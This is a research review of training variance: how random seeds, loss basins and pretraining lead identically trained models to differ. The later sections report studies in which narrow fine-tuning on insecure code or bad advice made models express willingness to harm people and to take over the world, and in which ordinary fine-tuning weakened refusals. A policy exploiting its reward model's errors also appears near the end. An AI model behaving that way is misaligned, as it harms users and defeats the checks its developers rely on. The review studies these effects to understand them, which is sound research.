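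The parenthesis models show that "simple" has no single meaning for all networks, so a developer can't tell which rule a network will learn just by judging which one looks simpler to a person. Weight decay favours solutions that need only small weights, which should strengthen a preference for simple rules, but it made one-layer and three-layer models more likely to compare the counts and two-layer models more likely to check the nesting. The rule learned also depended on the architecture. Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and none of them learned the counting rule. All scored above 60% on the stress test, whereas 24% of the transformers scored 0%.

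### Basins in the loss landscape

Another explanation for why runs differ is the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. If each setting of the weights is a location on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there, training moves downhill from a starting point. When several valleys have floors at about the same height, small differences at the start may determine which valley a run enters.

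Researchers use mode connectivity to look for such valleys. A mode is a low-loss solution that training has found, and two modes are connected if some path through the space of weights joins them without a rise in the loss. They are linearly connected if the straight line between them is such a path. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models, the points on this line are

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

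At α = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models. The height of the barrier between them is the largest value along the line of

L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

A set of models with almost no barriers between them occupies one basin.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) applied this method to the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the line between each pair of models and grouped the models by the size of the barriers. The models that did best on the lexical overlap part of HANS connected well with one another, as did those that did worst, but there were barriers between the two groups. Twelve of the 100 models fell into the smaller group, which treated sentences much like unordered sets of words.

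Models in the larger basin averaged 30% accuracy on pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, compared with 10% for models in the smaller basin. But the larger-basin models were also more likely to be misled by the constituent heuristic, which requires recognising grammatical units, so their higher accuracy did not simply reflect a better understanding of syntax.

Basin membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in scores between runs, which we calculated from the size, average and spread of each group. Scores within the larger basin had a standard deviation of 11 points, nearly as large as the 12 points for all 100 models. The two groups also differed slightly in ordinary accuracy, at 84.4% and 83.9%, so the held-out test partly reflected the difference between the basins.

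A run can stay in the same basin for the rest of its training. Juneja and colleagues followed 100 BERT models as they learned to recognise duplicate questions on Quora. Among models that shared a basin, those in the middle of the group moved closer to its centre, and only some near the boundary drifted towards the larger group. A developer might therefore be able to predict a model's final behaviour from an early checkpoint.

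Several results limit this account:

- The team could still join models from different basins by curved paths with almost constant loss, so the valleys are not completely separate.
- The more heavily pretrained RoBERTa had no clear groups on MNLI, although its barriers were about as high.
- On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models fell outside the main basin.
- Earlier studies of image classifiers mostly found a single basin for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

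The evidence is also mainly correlational, because nobody placed a run in a chosen basin and then observed its behaviour. In the closest thing to an intervention, Juneja and colleagues trained only BERT's output layer first and then the whole network. The groups largely disappeared, but the distribution of lexical overlap scores shifted only slightly. If basin membership were the main cause of the scores, one would expect a larger change. Pretraining may matter more than the basin or the fine-tuning procedure, since it determines where every fine-tuning run starts. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) lists several studies in which pretraining biased models toward hierarchical rules.

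### Predicting the rule from inside the model

If the difference between two models is visible in their internal calculations on ordinary data, a developer might predict their behaviour on new inputs without designing a stress test. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the ten of the same BERT models that did best on lexical overlap with the ten that did worst. They connected the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. Accuracy hardly fell at any layer when both models came from the same group. When they came from different groups, joining them in the early layers did no harm, but joining them in the last quarter of the network clearly lowered accuracy.

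The models therefore seem to process sentences similarly until near the end, where they come to rely on different cues. The comparison needed only ordinary MNLI data, but Brown and colleagues had already sorted the models by their HANS scores and did not test whether the method could have found the two groups without those scores.

Li and colleagues used attention heads to predict which rule a parenthesis model would follow. They looked for heads that tracked positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which never occur in a properly nested string. They searched for these heads using only ordinary strings, on which both rules give the same answer. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the stress test. Of the models that followed the rule, 68% had such a head, so its absence was much weaker evidence of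 which rule a model would follow.

When the predictor had seen similar models, a model's depth, number of heads and weight decay gave better predictions than the internal patterns of its heads, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.85 (0.5 is chance). For combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, the settings scored 0.54 and the heads' patterns scored 0.73. Internal patterns are therefore most useful when a developer has no record of how similar pipelines behave.

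The same approach worked less well on question formation. Li and colleagues searched 79 models, which differed essentially only in their seeds, for attention heads that focused on the main clause's auxiliary. Based on their figures, about 76% of the 59 models with such a head learned the hierarchical rule, compared with 40% of the 20 without one.

An attention pattern can predict which rule a model follows without causing the model to follow it. Making every attention head in the parenthesis models spread its attention evenly removed the patterns. Models with one type of tracking head then followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with another type followed it more. In question formation, the same treatment of the relevant heads changed stress-test accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. In the parenthesis models, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6%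 on average, and the size of a model's drop was a poor guide to the effect on new strings. An experiment on familiar inputs can therefore miss a component that strongly affects behavior on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues caution that they had hundreds of models and knew the candidate rules in advance. A developer with one large model usually has neither advantage. They also expect random variation and individual attention heads to matter less in larger models, which would make the same kind of analysis harder.

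## Do language models pretrained from different random seeds end up the same?

The random seed determined which rule the tiny question-forming and parenthesis models learned, but random variation may matter less in larger networks. Testing this on language models requires repeating pretraining, which takes far more computation than repeating fine-tuning. The few groups that have done so found that average benchmark scores barely depend on the seed, while individual answers, predictions of rare words and performance after further training depend on it more.

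### Average scores are mostly stable

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia family of language models in 2023 so that others could study how they change during training. It trained one model of each kind, because 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing, according to *Pythia* (2023). In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs for each of the five smallest sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), making ten models of each. All trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined the starting weights and how documents were grouped into training sequences.

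The team tested the models on eight standard tasks, including school science questions. Larger models did better, and models of the same size had similar accuracy whatever the seed. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both with 410 million weights. Their training loss had also spiked, so a developer could have noticed the problem without a special test.

Similar accuracy did not mean the same answers. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

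κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they gave the same answer to 62.5%. These small models make many mistakes, so they can disagree more often than more accurate models could on the same questions.

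Scores on tests of gender bias varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think the tests are unreliable, partly because some have few items, and that the models' real biases may differ much less. D'Amour and colleagues had interpreted similar variation among their five BERT pretraining seeds as underspecification. A second set of test items could help tell these explanations apart, since a real difference between seeds should appear in both sets.

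Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal representations. These classifiers did about equally well for every seed, so the models contained similar amounts of this information, although they could have arranged it differently.

Two 2026 studies of pre-pretraining, a short warm-up on artificial data such as strings of brackets before a model sees ordinary text, include smaller checks. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a 254-million-weight model with three seeds for 10 billion tokens each. They measured how similar each layer's activity was to that of every other layer in the same model. The pattern hardly changed between seeds, with correlations above 0.99. But two models could have the same pattern and still represent a given word differently,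 because this method doesn't compare representations across models. It also doesn't directly test whether the models give the same answers.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They ran two of their 3-billion-weight configurations, one with the warm-up and one without, with three seeds each. All their other results, including those for 7 billion weights, come from single runs.

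In one pair of those single runs, the models stayed close on average benchmark scores but came to differ widely on a narrower test. Two 3-billion-weight models received identical training on web text, but one started from random weights and the other from weights that had been through the warm-up. After 84 billion tokens, the warmed-up model was 0.8 points ahead on the average of ten benchmarks and 0.7 points behind on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. After 100 billion tokens, it was 1.6 points ahead on the benchmarks and 15.5 points behind on BLiMP. On another text mixture, the BLiMP gap was 10.3 points at 42 billion tokens and had shrunk to 1.2 points by 63 billion. A warm-up changes the starting weights more systematically than a new seed does, so this is only indirect evidence about seeds.

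### Seeds agree least on rare words

Benchmarks record which answer a model ranks highest, not how it distributes its probabilities. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the whole distribution over next tokens. They calculated the KL divergence between two models with different seeds in each context, then averaged it over contexts and pairs of seeds. They used five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set. Agreement between seeds changed in four phases during training.

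| Phase | Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Hardly changes | Give all tokens nearly equal probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises steeply | Learn how common each token is, whatever the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls steeply | Begin to use the context |
| Slow reconvergence | From about 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Make better use of text further back in the context |

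The third phase is surprising because the models' loss falls throughout training. The seeds move apart while each model gets better at predicting text. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, shows why this is possible. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the KL divergences from the true distribution to the two models in some context. The difference between the probabilities that the models give to any set of next tokens is then at most

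√(δ₁/2) + √(δ₂/2).

If both divergences are 0.5 nats, the limit is 1, which is no restriction. If both are 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.2. Two models must agree when both are close to the truth, but while they are still poor, they can improve in quite different ways.

This fits what happened in the last phase. Larger models, which predict text better, reconverged faster. The smallest models hardly reconverged and finished training with about as much disagreement as they had at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution. The largest in their study had 410 million weights, so it is unknown how much agreement would rise between models thousands of times larger.

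Agreement also varied with the kind of word, which the averages don't show. Models trained from different seeds agreed well when the next token was common or was a function word, such as "the" or "of", and less well when it was a noun, verb or adjective. On rare tokens, the trained models disagreed more than the untrained ones had. Untrained models agree because they all give nearly the same useless prediction, and training replaces this with predictions that depend on the seed.

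The result on rare tokens is relevant to unusual prompts because in both cases the training text contains little evidence about what comes next. Errors on rare text add little to the average loss, so training does little to correct them, and the seed has more influence on the model's predictions. If this trend continues, models trained from different seeds should differ most on prompts unlike anything in the training text.

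That is an extrapolation, because Fehlauer and colleagues sorted positions by how rare the next token was, not how unusual the context was, and a rare word can follow an ordinary sentence. Their sample of 4,662 tokens was also too small to contain very unusual contexts.

### A lottery in pretraining

Two models with similar pretraining loss can also respond differently to the same further training. Yang and Park (2026) studied this with 278 pretraining runs in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. Training so many models was practical because each had six layers and, judging by its dimensions, only about 1.6 million weights.

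The training text described an artificial world of 5,175 cities on a flat map. Each city appeared only as a code number, and the text stated geometric facts about groups of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The model never saw the coordinates, so it had to work out the cities' relative positions from these facts. The runs differed only in their starting weights and data order.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a task that was not in pretraining. Given four cities, the model had to calculate the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. Answers within 10 degrees counted as correct. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed the two regions, so a model needed an internal map that placed both in the same coordinate system.

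Guessing scores 0.06 on this test, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park said a run had generalised if it scored above 0.205, slightly more than the best score in a control group that had never seen facts connecting the two regions.

| Best accuracy on mixed regions during fine-tuning | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| Above 0.205 and below 0.30 | 47 |
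| 0.205 or less | 216 |

The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. About 78% of the runs failed to generalise. Median accuracy on new examples from within one region was 0.89, and runs that failed on mixed regions did as well on these examples as runs that succeeded.

The correlation between pretraining loss and accuracy on mixed regions was −0.41, so runs with lower loss did somewhat better on average. But choosing the runs with the lowest loss would have been little better than choosing at random for finding the good ones. Two of the 27 runs in the lowest-loss tenth scored 0.30 or more, compared with the one or two expected from random selection. With so few good runs, a modest benefit from choosing by loss can't be ruled out.

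A 5% band is fairly wide, so the researchers also compared models at the same loss. They took a checkpoint from each of 266 runs when its held-out loss first reached about 0.960, and fine-tuned it. Accuracy on mixed regions still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. A run's result at this point correlated at 0.84 with its result from the end of pretraining, so the differences had arisen before pretraining ended.

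When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models with ten seeds each, the pretraining seed explained about 74% of the variance in accuracy, more than the fine-tuning seed did. In the BERT experiments, the pretraining seed explained only about 16% of the variance on HANS. This may be because BERT's fine-tuning could draw on knowledge of syntax that every pretrained copy had, whereas the angle task depended on a map that few of the small models had learned properly.

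The team paired the starting weights from each of ten runs with the data orders from the other nine and pretrained the 90 new combinations. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. A developer therefore could not save the starting weights from a good run and expect them to work as well on reshuffled data.

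### Copying a model's representations and copying its outputs

These correlations don't show what makes a run good. Yang and Park suspected that the cause was the internal representation, the numbers the network computes for each city in its fifth layer, and tested this by changing those numbers.

They first gave models the true map by adding a signal based on each city's real coordinates to the network's internal activity during pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed regions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. With the coordinates shuffled among the cities, it stayed at 0.17. The improvement therefore came from the correct geometry, not from having a distinct label for each city.

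The second experiment copied what one model had learned into another, a technique called distillation. The team took a model that generalised well as the teacher and two that generalised badly as recipients. In representation distillation, the recipient continues training on ordinary pretraining text with an added penalty,

‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²,

where h₅(x) is the fifth-layer activity for text x. The penalty pulls the recipient's representation towards the teacher's. It stays in place during fine-tuning, which still uses only examples from within one region.

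For comparison, the team also distilled the teacher's behaviour by training the recipient to match its next-token probabilities on the same text.

| Treatment | First recipient | Second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the outputs reduced the KL divergence between the first recipient and the teacher from 0.060 to 0.026, and the second recipient came even closer to the teacher. But accuracy on the new task did not improve, and making the output-copying penalty five times stronger raised it only to 0.11 and 0.10. Two models can make similar predictions on the pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn next, because they compute those predictions from different representations.

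Nielsen and colleagues had shown that such hidden differences are possible, and in the city experiment one affected behaviour after fine-tuning.

The result depended on holding the copied representation in place during fine-tuning. When the team copied it and then fine-tuned normally, one recipient reached an accuracy of 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Even with the representation held in place, accuracy stayed far below the 0.90 that models achieved with the true map.

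The models with the best ordinary scores were also not necessarily the best teachers. When the team used 274 runs in turn as teachers for one recipient, the recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's accuracy under regularised fine-tuning, which penalises rapid changes to the model's own representation. In a smaller experiment with 29 teachers, the correlation with the teacher's accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning was −0.21. Yang and Park's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning often reshapes a model's representation to fit the training examples, so its results depend on that damage as well as on what the model knew beforehand.

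The control group shows that a representation can be hard to repair later. These models were pretrained without facts connecting the Americas with the rest of the world, and they built separate maps of the two regions. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalised, nor did any of another 25 runs in which the team supplied the missing facts after pretraining. Copying a representation from a teacher trained on connecting facts raised one such model from 0.08 to 0.32. The order of the training data can therefore matter as well as its content.

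### The same test on Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the distillation experiment on the ten Pythia seeds at 160 million and 410 million weights. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on sentences that gave each person's city and each city's country. For 240 of the people, the text also gave the person's country. They then tested the models on the countries of the other 160, so a model had to combine two facts it had learned separately. Guessing scores 0.05.

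After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. These ranges are much smaller than the sevenfold range in the city experiment, but large compared with the differences that van der Wal and colleagues found on standard benchmarks. Some of the spread among the larger models may come from two of the ten 410-million-weight runs, which were the outliers with loss spikes.

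Representation distillation improved the worst of the smaller models from 0.222 to 0.403, while a control that pulled the model towards its own earlier representation reached only 0.256. Among models with 410 million weights, copying from the last few layers raised one weak model from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and another from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. As before, copying outputs made the models' next-token choices agree with the teacher's 92% to 96% of the time, but left test accuracy near that of ordinary fine-tuning.

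The replication supports the claim that seeds give real language models different representations that affect later learning, but there are reasons for caution:

- The task was still synthetic, and each distillation condition used only two to four fine-tuning seeds.
- The method worked only in deep layers and with a weak penalty. An earlier attempt on the larger models, with shallower layers and stronger penalties, did no better than the control.
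- The reported accuracy was the best reached at any point during fine-tuning, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.
- One of the two strong teachers at 410 million weights scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range. The team had chosen the teachers by their scores under regularised fine-tuning, so which seeds count as good depends on the fine-tuning method.

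### How the results fit together

An average score can be stable across seeds even when accuracy on individual skills is not. Suppose a benchmark covers 25 skills, and a model's accuracy on each has a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds. If the skills vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is 5/√25 = 1 point. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on individual tasks was stable too, so the variation in their models must be mostly between questions within a task, or in abilities that the tasks do not cover.

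The evidence for stability is stronger for the uses that benchmarks represent. It comes from models pretrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, with ten runs at each size. A developer who pretrains such a model twice can expect similar average scores, unless one of the runs fails, which happens occasionally and is likely to show in the loss curve.

Some of the evidence for divergence comes from an artificial world in which success depended on one internal map. Large differences are more likely there than in a model with many ways to solve a task. But the results on rare words and two-fact questions come from the same Pythia models whose benchmark scores agreed. Similar benchmark scores therefore don't show that models pretrained from different seeds would behave alike on rare inputs or after the same fine-tuning. Refusals of harmful requests have to be tested separately,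 because developers mostly train them in after pretraining.

The results may differ with model size, and evidence quickly becomes scarce as models grow. The table lists repeated pretraining runs that differed only in their seeds.

| Study | Weights per model | Runs | Training text per run | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Park | About 1.6 million | 278 | Artificial facts about cities | Learning a new task |
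| Cheng and colleagues | 254 million | 3 per configuration | 10 billion tokens | Similarity between layers |
| Van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | 10 per size | About 300 billion tokens | Benchmarks, answers and representations |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3 billion | 3 for each of two configurations | 21 billion tokens | Benchmarks, grammar and recall of earlier text |
| *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* | 7 billion | 10 | 210 billion tokens | Benchmarks |

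The last row appears to be the largest published experiment of this kind as of October 2026. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten models with the Llama-2-7B architecture, trained from scratch. The researchers changed only the seed for the starting weights and kept the data mixture and loading procedure the same, so the experiment does not include the effect of data order. They compared benchmark results, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the saved models were not public, so other researchers could not test them on rare words or fine-tune them on a new task.

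Current general-purpose models often train on tens of trillions of tokens, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out. That is around a hundred times as much text as each of these ten models was trained on, and nobody has published a comparison of seeds at that scale.

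## Does safety-relevant conduct vary between equally trained models?

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests and give honest advice mostly by fine-tuning it on example answers or rewarding it for good ones. Researchers can study whether the random seed affects the result by looking at emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task sometimes produces bad conduct on unrelated subjects. The training data fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, much as the question-formation data fit two rules of grammar.

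### A narrow task and a broad change

In the best-known case, from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, recount that the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to programming. No training example contained such statements, and training on secure code did not have this effect.

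A model that writes insecure code only when asked for code would fit the training examples, and so would a model that acts against people's interests on every subject. The two would look the same on held-out examples of insecure code, so questions on other subjects serve as the stress test.

Even in this case the change was only partial. Betley and colleagues found that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions they had picked after seeing which ones gave interesting answers, and 6% were misaligned on 48 questions chosen in advance.

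### Twelve models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models from 2024 and 2025, the largest with 671 billion weights. They used LoRA to train one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another copy on secure code, and did this with two seeds. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (fully aligned). The effect of the insecure code is the difference

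Δ = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code,

which leaves out the damage that any fine-tuning can do.

Δ was statistically significant with both seeds in two of the 12 open models, and with only one seed in three others. Schreiber and Goldstein report six unaffected models in their text but seven in a table, and only seven is consistent with the total of 12.

| Model | Weights | Δ, first seed | Δ, second seed | Significant with |
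|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second seed |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second seed |

An effect that is significant with one seed but not the other doesn't prove that the seeds differ. The two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs were 1.36 points apart, a larger gap than for any model affected with only one seed. Some of the seven unaffected models might also be affected with other seeds. A model that became misaligned in half of all runs would have a one-in-four chance of showing no misalignment in two runs. In all five rows, the second seed gave the larger effect. If that seed put the training examples in the same order for every model, that order may explain the pattern,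 but five models are too few to tell.

The timing of the change is better evidence that the seed matters. Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints per run and looked for the last one without a significant effect. By that checkpoint, models had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill on average, but Qwen3-235B had learned 97% with one seed and 75% with the other. The seeds differed even more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of the coding task before its truthfulness fell with one seed, and none of it with the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the two figures were 100% and 6%.

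A training run can produce two checkpoints that write insecure code about equally well but answer unrelated questions differently. This is not quite underspecification in the strict sense, because the loss can keep falling after the skill stops improving. The learning rate also mattered. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its task performance, while Δ fell from 2.38 to 0.56.

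### When the broad change appears every time

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and this time all of them became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. The change came early, when the models had learned about 39% of the task on average. This may be partly because the test covers human safety, which is close to the subject of the training data. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful.

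Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for runs that learned a narrow task equally well without the broad change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model with 32 billion weights, on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate during training. If one of them had led to a narrower solution, some run would have combined a lower training loss with better conduct. They therefore calculated

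M = the largest value of S(A) − S(B) over pairs of runs in which A has the lower loss,

where S is a run's alignment score on questions outside finance.

M was small, and it shrank roughly as a power law as the team evaluated more answers. Sampling noise would shrink this way, because the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of answers, whereas a real difference between two runs would level off above zero. The team therefore found no sign that any schedule produced a well-aligned alternative at the same loss. Zhang and colleagues caution that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions with the same problem. They tested one model on one dataset and compared training loss, not held-out loss.

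They also found that, in most of their settings, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This may explain why Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear after models had nearly mastered the coding task.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) have offered a reason why the broad solution should win. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, report their findings as follows:

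- A narrow solution exists, and a model can learn it if training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model's probabilities from moving away from a reference.
- When the changes to the weights are equally large, the broad solution has the lower loss.
- The broad solution also survives small disturbances to the model better.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the same work shows that the broad solution is much easier to reach. If so, this is a form of simplicity bias, and the near-optimal set contains well-behaved models that ordinary fine-tuning rarely produces. Training more copies with new seeds would therefore seldom find one.

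The results on insecure code vary more, perhaps because the broad solution has a smaller advantage there. Similarly, in question formation, runs learned the same rule when the data strongly favoured it and different rules at some intermediate mixtures. Testing this explanation would require measuring the broad solution's advantage on both code and advice in the same models with many seeds, which nobody has yet done.

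### Small changes in the training data

How broadly misaligned a model becomes depends on features of its training data that have little to do with harm. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad advice as programming exercises and insecure code as advice. Models trained on the code versions gave fewer misaligned answers in every comparison, 52.5% fewer on average. The content was the same, but the advice format is closer to the test questions.

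They then asked whether closeness to the training data predicts how badly a model will answer a given prompt. Using six models with between 14 and 32 billion weights and four training datasets, they formed 12 combinations. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity for each of 822 test prompts and averaged its activity over the training prompts. The distance between a test prompt and the training data was

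distance = 1 − cosine similarity(activity for the prompt, average activity for the training prompts).

After fine-tuning, prompts at a small distance drew the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because the team averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the network layer that gave the best correlation. Zhang and colleagues used another method and similarly found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict 20% to 50% of the variance in its later scores on different questions.

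Misalignment is broad but not uniform. A fine-tuned model's behavior on a new prompt depends on how the original model represents that prompt, and two fine-tuning runs from the same starting weights share that representation. Training data in different formats appear to lead to different broad solutions. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted the direction in a model's internal activity that separates misaligned from aligned answers. In one model, the directions from fine-tuning on medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (−0.04).

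An accidental difference in the data can reverse a conclusion. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist becoming misaligned a second time. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They tested only one model, and their comparison shows how sensitive the result is to the data, not how much it varies between seeds.

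Studies disagree on whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the size of the effect correlated with a model's number of weights, at 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that susceptibility varied widely among eight open models tested on 13 datasets but had no clear relationship to size. The code correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion weights, so a comparison of smaller models could easily miss it. The study of 13 datasets also used only one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and dataset, so it is unclear how much of the variation between models is variation between runs.

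### Refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models from 2024, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two general question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share each model fulfilled.

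In every case the share rose substantially above that of the original model, whatever the seed. The amount varied. After four passes through one dataset, the 1-billion-weight model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Random choices during text generation account for some of that gap. At a rate near 78%, they would give a standard deviation of at most

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 440) ≈ 2 percentage points.

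A range of nine points among five models is more than this source alone would usually produce, but Fraser and colleagues present it as their most extreme case. A second experiment suggests that the data was the main cause. When the researchers trained the 1-billion-weight model on its own answers to the same questions, its refusals weakened far less.

Pretraining can leave differences that a test of the finished model misses. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with about one billion weights. They continued pretraining each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% of what the model had already seen. One kind was ordinary web text, and another consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six copies received the same fine-tuning and then scored within about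 one point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

Every copy then went through identical preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that evaluators prefer. This training did not specifically target refusals, but it reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Across three seeds for the later stages, these reductions had standard deviations of only 0.8 and 0.1 points. The safety text helped only if it came last, and the same amount had almost no effect on a model that had already trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

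The copies differed in their data, not their seeds, so the experiment is not a pure case of underspecification. It resembles the result of Yang and Park, in which models with similar pretraining losses responded differently to the same fine-tuning. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about how the pretraining seed itself affects refusals. It compared 150 models with one billion weights and found that the pattern of harmful requests a model refused correlated at 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run and at 0.811 between runs with different seeds.

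### Reward models

Developers also train reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers of which people preferred one. If r(x, y) is its score for answer y to prompt x, the standard formula for the probability that people prefer y₂ to y₁ is

P(y₂ preferred) = σ( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

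The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to both changes no prediction. Two reward models can therefore fit the data equally well and give very different scores. This kind of underspecification is harmless when a developer compares answers to one prompt, because both models rank them in the same order.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including D'Amour and Heller, found a more serious kind of variation in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained T5, a 2019 language model design, five times at each of three sizes between 220 million and 3 billion weights, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 per task and size, and added a small penalty to the loss to remove the arbitrary constant in the reward scores. Held-out accuracy barely varied. On summaries of Reddit posts,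 the largest reward models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The researchers then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of several answers that a separate language model had written to each prompt. With 16 answers to choose from, two reward models with different pretraining seeds selected different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful replies. Reward models from other pretraining seeds also scored the selected answers much lower than the model that had selected them did. Reward models that shared its pretraining gave those answers higher scores than the models from other seeds did, which suggests that they shared some of its errors.

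As a language model was trained on the scores, the reward models disagreed more and more about how to rank its answers. The language model learned to write answers that its own reward model scored highly, and these looked less and less like the answers in the preference data. The training process itself pushes the inputs towards one reward model's mistakes, unlike the shift caused by a new camera in a clinic. This is closer to the theorem of D'Amour and colleagues, which aims a shift at one particular network.

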